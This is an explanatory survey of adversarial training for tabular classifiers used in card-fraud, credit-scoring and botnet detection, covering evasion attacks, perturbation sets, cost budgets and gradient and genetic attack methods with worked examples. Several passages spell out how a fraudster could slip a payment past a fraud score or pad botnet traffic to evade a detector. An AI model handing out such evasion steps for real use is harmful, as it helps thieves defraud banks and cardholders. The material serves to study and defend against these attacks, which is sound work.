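# Adversarial training of tabular classifiers against evasion: what it protects, what it costs and where it fails

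## Feature-based classifiers, evasion attacks and training against them

Banks, lenders and network operators use tabular classifiers, which are machine-learning models that assign a class, such as "fraud" or "legitimate", to a row of a table. The columns a model reads are its features. A card payment has features such as amount, account age and merchant type, while a stretch of network traffic has features such as connection counts and byte totals. The people whose data is classified often have a stake in the result, and many of them can change some of the features. An evasion attack alters an input to a trained model so that the model gives the wrong class. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) distinguishes evasion from poisoning, in which the attacker tampers with training. Adversarial training generates altered inputs during training and trains the model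 to give them their correct labels. It is one of three kinds of defence against evasion that NIST considers resilient.

Take an invented payment of 940 euros from an account 12 days old. It is the fourth payment on the card within an hour, and the goods are going abroad. A simple linear classifier might score it like this:

score = 0.002 × amount − 0.01 × account age + 0.3 × payments this hour + 0.8 × foreign delivery

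Foreign delivery counts as 1 for yes and 0 for no, so the terms add up to 1.88 − 0.12 + 1.2 + 0.8 = 3.76. If the bank blocks everything above 3, the payment fails. If the thief instead buys something for 540 euros, the score drops to 2.96 and the payment goes through, although the card is still stolen. *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems* (Brückner and Scheffer, 2011) describes card fraudsters who similarly avoid setting off alerts by adapting the amounts they charge per transaction and per day, and the types of business where they charge them. In *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring* (Niewzwaag, Veth and colleagues, 2026), the manipulators are loan applicants who alter self-reported fields. The change can also be much smaller than 400 euros. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues, 2025), a review of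 53 studies, gives the example of a fraud model whose classification changes when a payment goes from 100 euros to 101.

### From payments to rows and back

The thief changed the bank's data indirectly, by buying something else, and the bank's software computed a new row from that purchase. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes the problem space, which contains real objects such as payments, programs or network traffic, from the feature space, which contains the lists of numbers that the model reads. The feature mapping φ turns an object z into its row x = φ(z). A feature-space attack edits x directly, whether or not any object could produce the result, while a problem-space attack edits z. An attack is realizable if a real, working object produces the altered row.

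An attacker usually cannot work out the best edit in feature space and then build an object to match, because φ has no inverse. Many different sequences of purchases produce the same row, so the thief cannot tell from the row alone what to buy. Other rows match no possible sequence, such as one that records zero payments this hour on a card that is making a payment now. If φ is differentiable, the attacker can still trace the gradient (the direction in which the score changes fastest) back to the object. For software, φ is typically neither invertible nor differentiable, so the attacker has to search by trial and approximation.

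Suppose the thief wants to spend the full 940 euros and splits it into two payments of 470. The split is meant to change only the amount, but it also makes the second payment the fifth of the hour, so that payment scores 0.94 − 0.12 + 1.5 + 0.8 = 3.12 and the bank blocks it. Pierazzi and colleagues call such by-products side-effect features and write them as η. An attacker who plans a change δ aims for x + δ but ends up at x + δ + η, and η can help or hurt the attacker. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) describes the lack of an inverse mapping from features to traffic as a significant barrier for attackers. It also criticizes existing problem-space attacks on network intrusion detectors for not checking that the altered traffic is still malicious.

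Pierazzi and colleagues prove that a problem-space attack can exist only if a feature-space attack exists within the limits that real objects impose. A model that withstands every permitted edit of the row therefore withstands every real object too, as long as the defender's list of permitted edits includes every edit that a real object could produce. The converse does not hold, because a successful edit of the row may not correspond to any real object.

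### How a table differs from an image

Much of the method comes from image recognition, where an input is a grid of pixels, each a number from 0 to 255, and an attacker can alter any pixel independently of the rest. Tables mix amounts, counts, yes-or-no flags and categories, and an attacker cannot edit them as freely. A category such as merchant type usually becomes a group of columns with a single 1 among zeros (one-hot encoding), so a value of 0.4 in the supermarket column is meaningless. Some features are immutable, meaning that the attacker cannot change them or can do so only at prohibitive expense. Dyrmishi and colleagues give blood group and date of birth as examples. Other columns are linked by rules called constraints. If a lender stores total debt as the sum of mortgage and card debt, a simple validity check will reject a row in which only the total has been lowered. Financial models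 can also have their own restrictions. *Adversarial Robustness in Financial Machine Learning* (2025) mentions monotonic ones, which might stop a credit score from improving as missed payments rise.

The harder difference between images and tables is what counts as a small change. Image researchers measure a change with a norm, which reduces it to one number: L∞ is the largest change to any single feature, L2 is the straight-line distance, and L0 is the number of features changed. If that number stays under a small budget, written ε, the altered picture looks the same to a person, who would still give it the old label. Rows of a table have no equivalent visual check. Switching an applicant from "employed" to "unemployed" changes only one field, the smallest L0 distance possible, but as Dyrmishi and colleagues point out, it describes a different applicant, whom the lender may be right to refuse.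 Columns also have different units. One euro and one year count as equal steps until somebody rescales them, and choosing the scale requires a judgement about the attacker.

Silva, Maia and colleagues (2026), in *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models*, built a partial substitute into a testing tool called AURORA. The tool adds the distance over numerical columns to the number of altered category columns, then discounts any attacked row whose total exceeds a threshold. The threshold is two for each categorical feature plus the absolute median of each numerical feature. This catches rows with extreme changes, but a valid switch of category alters exactly two columns, one turning off and one turning on, so on its own it always falls within the threshold. An attack can therefore still change the employed applicant to unemployed without penalty.

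### Spam filters and the first games

NIST dates the earliest known work on evasion to 1988, but research on spam shaped the subject. Spammers had learned to fool word-based filters by inserting innocent words. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, modelled this as a game in which the filter and the spammer know each other's costs and payoffs. The spammer makes the lowest-cost set of changes that gets a message through, and gives up if the cost exceeds the gain. For each arriving message, the filter works out which original spam messages the spammer could have turned into it and adds up their probabilities. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, thought it unrealistic that a spammer would know the filter perfectly (later called a white-box attack), so they let the attacker send test messages and observe the verdicts (a black-box attack). They proved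 that, against linear classifiers with continuous features, a manageable number of queries finds an evasion whose cost is close to the minimum. This evasion puts the whole change into the feature with the most weight per unit of cost. Brückner and Scheffer later had the learner commit to a model first and the attacker respond to it, which economists call a Stackelberg game. They also warned that a defence against pure malice can be too pessimistic, because a fraudster wants money, which is not the exact opposite of what the defender wants.

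### Counting errors before and after an attack

The counts from the 2004 experiments make all the usual measures easy to see. Dalvi and colleagues used 481 spam messages and 2,412 legitimate ones from a linguistics mailing list. In their simplest scenario, the spammer could only add words, up to 20 per message. The counts below come from the setting that penalized a false alarm ten times as heavily as a missed spam.

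| | Spam caught | Spam missed | Legitimate flagged | Legitimate passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary filter, unaltered mail | 387 | 94 | 2 | 2,410 |
| Ordinary filter, words added | 0 | 481 | 2 | 2,410 |
| Adversary-aware filter, words added | 388 | 93 | 0 | 2,412 |

A table of this kind is a confusion table, and the standard measures are ratios of its cells.

| Measure | Definition | Ordinary, unaltered | Ordinary, attacked | Adversary-aware, attacked |
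|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | correct verdicts ÷ all messages | 96.7% | 83.3% | 96.8% |
| Recall | spam caught ÷ all spam | 80.5% | 0% | 80.7% |
| Precision | spam caught ÷ all alarms | 99.5% | 0% | 100% |
| False positive rate | legitimate flagged ÷ all legitimate | 0.08% | 0.08% | 0% |

Clean accuracy is accuracy on unaltered rows, which is 96.7% for the ordinary filter. Robust accuracy is the share of rows that the model still classifies correctly after a stated attack, and it means little unless the attack is named. It also depends on which rows are counted. Under attack, the ordinary filter catches no spam, so its robust accuracy on spam alone is zero, but on all the mail it is 83.3% because most mail is legitimate and the spammer doesn't alter it. The adversary-aware filter did recover accuracy, but against exactly the spammer whose costs and options the researchers had built into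 it.

Dyrmishi and colleagues define attack success rate as the share of attacked rows that the model gets wrong. The spammer altered the 387 messages that the filter would have caught, and all of them got through, so the rate is 100%. If a researcher attacks every malicious row, the successes will include rows that the model would have missed anyway. Silva and colleagues use the term only for attacks that aim at a particular class. They separately report a misclassification rate, the share of predictions that change under attack, which can be computed without the true labels. Here it would be 387 of 2,893 messages, or 13.4%. Two papers may therefore use the same name for different measures.

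All of these figures hold for one threshold. The AUC, or area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, covers every threshold. The curve plots recall against the false positive rate as the threshold changes, and the area under it equals the chance that a random malicious row scores higher than a random legitimate one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. A spammer who stops editing as soon as a message falls below the threshold may leave it scoring higher than nearly all legitimate mail. The AUC then hardly changes, while recall at the threshold in use drops to zero.

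### The min-max objective

In 2013 two groups independently showed how to find evasive inputs efficiently by following gradients, and attention shifted from spam to neural networks that classify images. Training on such inputs followed within a few years. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave the practice the form that most later work uses, borrowing from robust optimization, a tradition they trace back to the statistician Abraham Wald. Their experiments used small images of handwritten digits and everyday objects. The objective is:

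min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

In the formula, x is a row and y is its true class. The change δ is a list of numbers to add to the features, and the perturbation set S contains every change the attacker may make. The loss L grows as the model gives less probability to the true class. It depends on the model's parameters θ, such as the 0.002 and the 0.3 in the payment score. The inner maximum selects the permitted change that raises the loss most. E averages that worst-case loss over the rows and labels expected in use, and the outer minimum chooses the parameters that make the average as small as possible. The formula assumes the purely hostile attacker that Brückner and Scheffer had cautioned against. Any costs that hold a real attacker back must be built into S.

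In practice, a program alternates between the two halves, attacking the current model and then updating its parameters on the attacked rows. The usual attack is projected gradient descent (PGD), which steps repeatedly in the direction that raises the loss and returns to the allowed set whenever a step leaves it. *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues, 2022) reserves the name adversarial training for methods that keep generating new attacks in this way. In adversarial retraining, the developer attacks a finished model once, adds the altered rows to the data and trains again. Retraining also works for models without gradients, such as decision trees, but the altered rows are attacks on the old model.

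The defender chooses S. If the loss is close to zero for every change in S, no attack in S succeeds, and Mądry and colleagues claim perfect robustness only against attacks in the set they choose. This guarantee depends on finding the true maximum of the loss, but PGD finds strong attacks without proving that no stronger one exists. If S contains cuts of up to 200 euros to the earlier payment of 940 euros, the worst case is a payment of 740 euros, which scores 3.36, so the bank still blocks it and the classifier is robust on this row. A thief who cuts 400 euros still gets through. So does a thief who spends the full 940 euros and has the goods sent to an address in the cardholder's own country, because the foreign-delivery term disappears and the score falls to 2.96. The bank could add both moves to S and train again, at the risk of blocking honest customers whose payments look the same.

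## Describing what an attacker can change

The defender writes the perturbation set S before training starts, and can do it in four steps: mark the features that the attacker cannot touch, give the others ranges and types, write down the rules that connect features, and choose a budget. Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *Constrained Adaptive Attack*, put the result into one line:

S(x) = { δ : ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε and x + δ satisfies Ω }

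Ω is the list of rules a valid row must obey, and ‖δ‖ₚ is the size of the change δ under the Lₚ norm. Each row x has its own set of allowed changes, because a change that is valid in one row can break a rule in another.

### One loan application, step by step

An invented application for a $10,000 loan over 36 months, at 1% interest a month, serves as an example. Its rules come from Lending Club, an American lender whose loan records are public. In *A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space*, Simonetto, Dyrmishi and colleagues (2021) turned those records into a 47-feature dataset for predicting, at the time of application, whether the borrower will repay.

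They treat 19 of the features as immutable because the lender controls them. In *FraudBench*, Zeng, Bi and colleagues (2026) similarly specify that an attacker may influence self-reported fields but cannot freely alter credit-bureau records, the platform's internal risk scores or account history. In the invented application, the borrower chooses the amount and the term, but the lender sets the interest rate.

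Failing to specify what an attacker can change can produce attacks that nobody could carry out. *Foe for Fraud* (2025) reports an attack that got a fraudulent card payment past a logistic regression model by shifting features by about 2.2 each, with hardly any change to the time or amount. The shifted features are principal components, weighted mixtures of the original fields. A fraudster can't set these directly, and without the original fields, an outsider can't tell whether any real purchase would produce the new values. Zeng and colleagues include a card dataset anonymized in this way and could not write meaningful rules for it.

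The description also specifies each feature's range and type. Simonetto, Dyrmishi and colleagues limit each feature to the range between its lowest and highest values in the training data. This is convenient, but it leaves out attackers who request a loan larger than any in that data. The type records whether a feature is continuous, a whole number or a category, so that an attack cannot produce a loan term of 41.7 months.

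The rules between features take the most work. The Lending Club data has ten, seven of them non-linear. One is the formula for the monthly instalment I, given the loan amount L, the monthly rate R and the term T:

I = L × R(1 + R)^T ÷ ((1 + R)^T − 1)

This gives $332.14 for the invented application. Another rule is that the number of open accounts cannot exceed the total number of accounts. Simonetto, Dyrmishi and colleagues write all such rules in a small language of arithmetic, comparisons, "and" and "or". The rules can also refer to a feature's original value, so a rule can allow a number to rise but not fall.

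### Repairing or rejecting an invalid row

Suppose the model scores rows with high instalments as riskier, and an attack lowers the instalment to $280 without changing anything else. The row is now inconsistent, because its other values imply an instalment of $332.14. Simonetto, Dyrmishi and colleagues measure such violations by translating every rule into a penalty that equals zero when the row satisfies the rule. For an equation, the penalty is the gap between the two sides, here 332.14 − 280 = 52.14. For "open accounts ≤ total accounts", it is the number of open accounts in excess of the total. Their gradient attack subtracts these penalties from the loss it tries to raise, so an edit that fools the model but badly breaks a rule adds little to the attack's objective.

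The attack can also repair the row. *Constrained Adaptive Attack* adds an operator that recomputes any feature defined by an equation from the other features. In the example, this returns the instalment to $332.14, so the attacker gains nothing. An applicant can lower the instalment and still obey the formula by borrowing less or repaying over a longer term. Borrowing about $8,430 brings it to $280 a month, and spreading the $10,000 over 60 months brings it to $222.44 if the lender keeps the same rate.

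The remaining option is to reject invalid rows. *Tabular Bench* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) assumes that a monitoring system quarantines any row that breaks a rule and returns a refusal, so the benchmark counts an invalid row as a failed attack.

An attack's success depends heavily on whether it applies the rules during the search or only afterwards. On the Lending Club data, ordinary PGD changed the model's prediction on 22.2% of the loans that Simonetto, Dyrmishi and colleagues attacked, but none of the altered rows were valid. They then used a solver to look for a valid row near each altered one. It found one for 2.43% of the loans, and the model classified all of these valid rows correctly. A search that aimed for valid rows from the start succeeded on 97.48% of the loans.

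Zeng and colleagues measured the same effect with a single attack on the same lender's data. When they attacked a neural network without constraints and discarded the invalid rows at the end, an average of 3.7 successful attacks remained. When they corrected the rows during the attack and froze the features that a borrower cannot control, the same budget produced an average of 2,832.3. A defender who filters only at the end would have almost nothing to train on and could mistake the attack's failure for robustness in the model. On a dataset of online card payments, correcting rows during the attack also raised the number of valid successes, but freezing the features outside the attacker's control then suppressed them, because a valid row can still require changes that no attacker can make.

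*Constrained Adversarial Perturbation* (2025) offers a procedure for learning the rules from data when no specification exists, and Dyrmishi and colleagues list other attacks that learn their rules this way. Such rules record what past customers happened to do, so they may forbid combinations that an attacker could submit, such as a high income with a tiny loan, if nobody in the data had both.

### Distance, cost and profit

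Under these rules, the applicant can still request any valid amount over any available term. The defender sets a budget to specify how much of this freedom to defend against.

Most of the work on Lending Club's data defines the attacker's budget as a distance. Simonetto, Dyrmishi and colleagues scale every feature to run from 0 to 1 and give their attacks an L2 budget of 0.2. An attacker can then move one feature by a fifth of its range, or four features by a tenth each. If one applicant in the data earned a million dollars a year, a fifth of the income range is about $200,000. Switching from a 36-month loan to a 60-month one may only require ticking a different box, but if the lender offers just those two terms, the switch changes at least one column by 1, far more than the budget allows. *Tabular Bench* also uses L2, on the grounds that the norm is well established and that nobody has compared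 the proposed alternatives with one another or with human judgement.

Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2023), in *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, argue that distance is the wrong thing to limit. A fraudster who gets $2,000 past the filter instead of $200 does not care that the difference is easy to see. What holds the fraudster back is expense. Their cost-bounded attacker looks for any valid row x′ that changes the verdict on x, subject to

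c(x, x′) ≤ ε

Here c is the cost of turning x into x′, and ε can be a sum of money. In the experiments, the total cost is the sum of the costs of the individual edits. Unlike a norm, a cost can apply to categorical features as easily as to numerical ones, and it can be higher for raising a feature than for lowering it.

A flat budget still treats all rows as equally tempting. Kireev and colleagues therefore add the gain g, which is what the attacker earns if the altered row gets through. The difference between gain and cost is the attacker's utility, and a utility-bounded attacker goes ahead only if it reaches a chosen margin τ:

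g(x′) − c(x, x′) ≥ τ

If the edits do not affect the gain, g(x′) equals g(x) and the condition becomes

c(x, x′) ≤ g(x) − τ

The right-hand side is the attacker's budget, which differs from row to row. With a margin of $50, a thief will spend up to $150 to push through a $200 transaction and up to $1,950 for a $2,000 one. With a margin of $500, the thief will not attack the smaller transaction but will still spend up to $1,500 on the larger one. If a new stolen card costs $20, a defender who sets a flat budget of $10 for every transaction assumes that nobody will switch cards, even to steal $2,000.

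### What the choice of budget did in practice

Kireev and colleagues tested these ideas on three datasets. They took prices from darknet markets where they could and made assumptions elsewhere.

| Dataset | What the attacker can change | Gain | Accuracy, no defence | Accuracy without the changeable features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TwitterBot, about 3,400 accounts | activity counts, $0.025 to $2 each | number of followers | 77.5% | 77.3% |
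| IEEECIS, about 600,000 payments | device $0.10, email domain $0.20, card type $20 | payment amount | 75.5% | 68.5% |
| HomeCredit, about 300,000 loan applicants | 28 of 33 features, from $0.10 for an email field to $10,000 for one step in a credit score | loan amount | 68.0% | 55.6% |

The last column comes from a crude defence that blanks out every feature the attacker can change. The resulting model is immune to the assumed attacks, so adversarial training is worthwhile only if it produces a more accurate model. On TwitterBot there was no accuracy left to gain, and Kireev and colleagues trained defences only for the other two datasets.

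The HomeCredit costs show how much such a list depends on judgement. Zeng and colleagues would treat credit scores from outside agencies as unchangeable, but Kireev and colleagues treat them as changeable because a borrower can pay somebody with a good record to share a line of credit. They assume that each such arrangement costs $10,000 and closes half the gap to a perfect score, so going from 0.5 to 0.75 costs the same as going from 0.9 to 0.95. They say the model is not fully realistic.

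Attacks on undefended models were profitable. Attackers could get nearly every test payment in IEEECIS past TabNet, a neural network designed for tables, at an average profit of $125. On HomeCredit, the average profit ranged from $400,000 to $600,000, although this counts the entire loan as profit.

Adversarial training worked when it assumed the right kind of attacker. Models trained with a cost budget failed against a cost-bounded attacker only when the attacker spent more than the defender had assumed. On IEEECIS, models trained with a utility margin failed against a profit-seeking attacker only when the attacker would accept less profit than that margin. The HomeCredit results were less clear, but even training with a margin of a million dollars, which leaves most rows with little or no budget, cut the attack's success rate by 40% without reducing accuracy.

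Models trained against profit-seekers also became more robust to cost-bounded attackers on both datasets. Training with a flat cost budget was much less reliable against profit-seekers. It helped on IEEECIS, but at a budget of $30 it reduced accuracy so much that blanking out the three editable features was the better choice. All three edits together cost $20.30, so a model that resists every attack within $30 has to ignore those features. On HomeCredit, flat-budget training brought little improvement over no defence, and with a budget of $4,000 the attacker's utility went up.

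That last result is the evidence that treating all rows as equally valuable can weaken protection. It shows that a flat budget can leave the most expensive rows exposed, but not that the lender would have lost less money with no defence. Kireev and colleagues define utility as the average profit over successful attacks, so if training blocks many attacks on small loans and leaves the large ones open, utility rises even though the attacker may be taking less in total.

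The assumption that edits don't change the attacker's gain also matters. When Kireev and colleagues let the attacker raise the payment amount, at a cost of one dollar for each dollar added, utility-bounded training still did better than no defence. But models trained against attackers who demanded a larger profit were sometimes more robust than models trained against attackers who would accept any profit, which is the opposite of what the margins should produce.

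### When the attacker edits one table and the model reads another

So far the attacker has directly edited the columns that the model reads. In card payments, the attacker can change some columns only indirectly, as the thief did by splitting a purchase in two. *FRAUD-RLA* (2025) separates raw features, such as the amount and the merchant's country, from aggregated features, which the bank computes from the history of a card or payment terminal. A thief may not know which aggregated features the bank computes.

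One approach is to edit the computed features while keeping them consistent with one another. *FENCE* (Chernikova and Oprea, 2019) does this for a detector of botnets, which are networks of infected computers under an attacker's control. The detector uses 756 features, including the total, smallest and largest number of bytes that a computer sent per connection on each of 17 common ports within a time window. The attacker may only add traffic, because removing any could stop the malware from working. Whenever the attack changes one feature, update functions adjust the related ones.

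In one case, their attack added a connection that carried 112,404 bytes in 87 packets, or 1,292 bytes per packet. If the attack had tried to send 200,000 bytes in the same 87 packets, each would have averaged 2,299 bytes, which is over the network's limit of 1,500. The update function would have reduced the byte count to 130,500 and then recomputed the port's totals and extremes. Twelve added connections were enough to make the detector classify an infected machine as benign. With a large enough budget, the attack succeeded on 99% of the malicious test rows.

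This works when the computed features follow a few known formulas, but it gets much harder when they depend on many other rows. Melo, Bravo and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial training for tabular data with attack propagation*, give the example of a feature that counts a card's transactions over the last 24 hours. Raising the count from 5 to 12 means finding seven other transactions and moving them into the window, and each move changes other counts. Melo and colleagues, most of them at the fraud-detection company Feedzai, therefore let the attack edit only the raw fields, then carry each edit forward into the computed features.

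Some features can be recalculated with simple arithmetic. If a card has spent $1,200 in the past hour, including the current $100 payment, cutting that payment to $50 reduces the total to $1,150. If the thief switches to another card, the transaction count restarts at 1. Changing the time is harder, because a payment made three hours later falls into a window with different surrounding payments. Recomputing the features exactly for every trial edit would be too slow, so Melo and colleagues estimate them. For busy groups, such as all payments to a large shop, they look up the average value for the new hour. For small groups, such as one card's payments, they train regression models on payments shifted by between a minute and a week, with the features recomputed exactly. They dropped the features that these models estimated badly, which did not noticeably hurt the classifier.

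Melo and colleagues interviewed fraud experts, then drew up a budget that assigns points to each change an attacker can make. Faking a network address takes 3 points and faking a location takes 4. Shifting the time takes up to 18, and changing the amount up to 26. Using a new card number takes 33, and using an entirely different card takes 49. The most extreme combination of changes adds up to 100. Melo and colleagues describe the values as well motivated but illustrative.

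Training starts from a classifier fitted to unaltered data, in this case a set of boosted decision trees, and then repeats four steps:

1. Pick a share of the fraudulent payments in the training data.
2. For each one, search for the raw edits within the budget that lower the fraud score most, carrying every trial edit forward into the computed features.
3. Put the altered payments in place of the originals and continue training.
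4. Attack the fraudulent payments in a separate validation set, and stop once performance on them no longer improves.

Melo and colleagues used about 34 million online payments from a payment network, 1.2% of them fraudulent, with around 250 computed features. They trained on ten weeks of data, validated on the next four and tested on the six after that. Because a bank can investigate only a limited number of alarms, they measured the area under the ROC curve up to a false positive rate of 1%. At that rate, the ordinary classifier caught 58% of fraud.

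Under moderate attacks, adversarial training prevented a loss of about 30% in this measure. Under the most aggressive attacks, the ordinary classifier did no better than guessing, while the adversarially trained models remained effective. Their performance on unaltered payments fell by 4% to 7%, with the largest drop for the models trained on the strongest attacks. The simulated fraudsters paid the same prices in training and in testing, so the results show that the method works if the price list is right, which was not tested.

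### Sets that are too small and sets that are too large

If the defender trains against too small a set of changes, an attacker can use the ones left out. Melo and colleagues trained one model with a budget of 30, which is too small to cover a new card number. That model resisted small attacks better than models trained on a wider range, but the wider training protected against more kinds of attack. The exact budget mattered less than which edits it covered. Budgets of 65 and 82 both cover a switch of card, and they gave about the same robustness. Kireev and colleagues found the same problem with budgets set in dollars. When the defender trained for a budget of $10 and the attacker had $1,000, the attacker made a high profit.

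A defender who is unsure what an attacker can change can err toward assuming too much. Kireev and colleagues point out that the defender needs only a lower bound on the attacker's costs, because a model that resists an attack at one cost also resists the same attack at a higher cost. But lowering the assumed costs enlarges the set of changes the model must resist. Simonetto, Dyrmishi and colleagues note that with a large enough budget an attack can always succeed, because even a genuine row from the other class then counts as an altered version of the original row.

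Training makes this worse, because the min-max objective keeps the original label y on every altered row. The applicant who cuts the request from $10,000 to $8,430 has followed every rule, and may now be able to repay. If the defender includes this change in S and keeps the label "will default", the model learns to refuse a reasonable loan. The original label is safe for edits such as opening twelve more connections from an infected computer, which is still infected, or changing the amount of a payment with a stolen card, which is still theft.

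Kireev and colleagues deliberately do not require an altered row to keep its true class, because they consider any feasible attack within the budget a threat. This is reasonable for stolen cards but harder to defend for loans, where their list of edits includes raising one's income at a cost of one dollar for each dollar added. An applicant who forges a payslip is as likely to default as before, while one who has found a better job may well repay. If their other details match, both send the lender the same row, so no choice of S can separate them and the lender would have to check the payslip.

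## Training a neural network on attacked rows

A perturbation set contains far too many altered rows to train on all of them. Adversarial training instead searches the set for the most damaging version of each row, and searches again as the network changes. The loop has five steps:

1. Take a batch of rows and their true classes, often 64 or a few hundred at a time.
2. Attack the current network on each row, changing only what the attacker can change and staying within the perturbation set.
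3. Run the altered rows through the network and compute the loss, with the original classes as the correct answers.
4. Adjust the network's weights to reduce that loss.
5. Discard the altered rows and repeat with the next batch. One pass through all the training data is an epoch, and training usually takes many.

The loop first holds the weights fixed and alters the row using the gradient of the loss with respect to the row, then holds the altered row fixed and updates the weights using the gradient with respect to them. Mądry and colleagues justify the update with Danskin's theorem, which implies that if the attack has found the worst case, the gradient at that row is also a gradient of the worst-case loss. If the attack is weak, the update may protect the model against the row the attack found but not against a worse one.

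The defender also chooses which rows to attack. A bank would normally attack only the fraudulent ones, as Melo and colleagues did, because honest customers do not try to get their payments blocked.

### The worst case for a linear model

For a linear model, the attack needs no search. The score is a weighted sum of the features plus a constant called the bias:

s(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b

Suppose the attacker wants a lower score and can raise or lower each changeable feature by up to ε. Changing feature i by δᵢ adds wᵢδᵢ to the score, whatever happens to the other features. The attacker therefore lowers every feature with a positive weight by ε and raises every feature with a negative weight by ε. Each of these changes takes ε|wᵢ| off the score, so

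worst-case score = s(x) − ε × (sum of |wᵢ| over the changeable features)

The formula is exact if the attacker can combine the changes freely. If features must stay within ranges, take whole-number values or obey rules that link them, the attacker has fewer options, and the formula may overstate what the attacker can do.

Suppose a fraudulent payment has an amount of 0.6 and an account newness of 0.5, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The bank blocks payments that score above 0. The thief can change the amount by up to 0.25 but not the account's newness.

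| | Weight on amount | Weight on newness | Bias | Score | Worst-case score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 2 | 1 | −1.3 | 0.4 | −0.1 |
| Model B | 1 | 2 | −1.2 | 0.4 | 0.15 |

Both models block the original payment, but only Model B still blocks it after the thief cuts the amount to 0.35. If a logistic function turns the scores into probabilities, both models give the original payment a 59.9% chance of being fraud, and both have a loss of 0.513 (the negative logarithm of that probability). Ordinary training on this row therefore favours neither model. On the attacked row, the loss is 0.744 for Model A and 0.621 for Model B, so adversarial training favours Model B.

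This preference depends on the assumption that the thief cannot change the account's age. If the thief can lower newness by 0.25 by buying an older account, but cannot change the amount, Model B falls to −0.1 and Model A only to 0.15. If the thief can change both features, both models fall to −0.35. In this example, training shifts the model's reliance from one feature to another, which helps only if the second feature is harder to change.

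### Projected gradient descent

In a neural network, the effect of one feature depends on the values of the others, so an attack uses the gradient in place of fixed weights. The gradient describes the network accurately only close to the current row. The simplest attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), computes the gradient once and moves every feature by the full ε in the direction that raises the loss. This gives the exact worst case for a linear model, but the result can be far from the worst case for a network whose gradient changes along the way.

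PGD takes smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α × sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, y)) )

Here α is the step size, ∇ₓL is the gradient of the loss with respect to the row, and Π moves the row back into the allowed set if the step has taken it outside. Many versions start from a random point within the budget so that the search does not always explore the same area.

To use PGD on a table, the developer has to keep immutable features fixed and repair values that make no sense. Zaro does both in *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026), which tests intrusion detectors on network traffic records with 82 features. The attack can change 42 of them, including the number, size and timing of the packets that the attacker sends. It does not change the server's responses or the protocol fields. Zaro then clips values to the range of the training data, rounds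 features that must be whole numbers, and reorders any minimum, mean and maximum that are out of order.

Zaro also converts the budget ε into a change in the original feature values, which is easier to judge. The budget applies to features on a standardized logarithmic scale, where a fixed step multiplies the original value. A budget of 0.2 lets the attacker multiply a typical changeable feature by about 1.9. A budget of 0.5 allows a factor of about 5, which Zaro treats as a stress test rather than a realistic attack.

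### Moving linked features together

Repairing a row after the attack can undo the change that fooled the network, as happened with the loan whose instalment returned to $332.14. The FENCE attack, which Chernikova and Oprea used on the botnet detector, avoids this by changing linked features in the same step. The developer first divides these features into families and chooses a representative for each. In the botnet data, each port has its own family of features, and the representative is the number of packets sent in each added connection.

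In each round, the program finds the changeable feature with the largest gradient. If that feature isn't linked to others, the program takes an ordinary gradient step. If it belongs to a family, the program changes the representative first and then recalculates the rest of the family. If the result is too far from the original row, the program halves the change until it fits the budget. The attack ends when the network's classification changes or the program reaches the round limit.

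On individual connection records, FENCE, which follows the gradient, fooled the network every time at an L2 distance of 2, while a version that picked features and amounts at random succeeded 73% of the time. On the detector with 756 features, the AUC fell from 0.98 to 0.93 at a distance of 8, then to 0.77 at 10 and 0.12 at 12. A defender who trained or tested only at 8 would have had little warning of the steeper drop at larger distances.

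FENCE requires someone to write the families and update functions for each application. Constrained PGD (CPGD), the gradient attack with penalties for broken rules, needs only the list of rules, but Simonetto, Dyrmishi and colleagues found that it produced valid evasions for only 9.85% of the loans they attacked and for none of the botnet rows. They attributed the botnet failure to the dataset's 360 rules, whose gradients can pull a row in conflicting directions.

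### Adaptive steps and repair

CAPGD (constrained adaptive PGD) is an attempt to fix CPGD. *Constrained Adaptive Attack* identifies four likely weaknesses in CPGD: it shrinks its steps on a fixed schedule, does not adjust to the search's progress, checks the rules too late and always starts from the original row.

CAPGD runs for ten iterations, starting with a step of 2ε. It decides whether to halve the step at checkpoints, the first two of which come at the third and fifth iterations. It halves the step if the loss rose in fewer than three-quarters of the iterations since the last checkpoint, or if the best loss has not improved since the last checkpoint and the step was not halved there. Each move combines 75% of the new step with 25% of the previous move, which limits abrupt changes of direction. After every iteration, CAPGD applies the repair operator that reset the instalment in the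 loan example. The whole search runs once from the original row and once from a random point within the budget.

Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy removed these parts one at a time. Without the adaptive step, the attack was much weaker, and one network's robust accuracy on hospital data rose from 10.2% to 42.3%. Removing the repairs made a difference only on the Lending Club loans, where the robust accuracy of the same type of network rose from 6.3% to 30.4%.

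CAPGD evaded the networks on 6,597 rows where no other gradient attack succeeded, and on all 132 rows where CPGD succeeded. Part of this gap may come from CPGD's settings. With ten iterations, its published schedule sets the first step to a tenth of the budget and makes each later step a tenth the size of the one before. If every gradient has a length of one, the ten steps together cover only about a ninth of the budget.

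### Genetic search

MOEVA, which stands for multi-objective evolutionary adversarial attack, does not use gradients at all. It is the search that succeeded on nearly all of the Lending Club loans. Simonetto, Dyrmishi and colleagues designed it to minimize three quantities at once:

- the probability that the model gives to the malicious class;
- the distance from the original row;
- the total penalty for broken rules.

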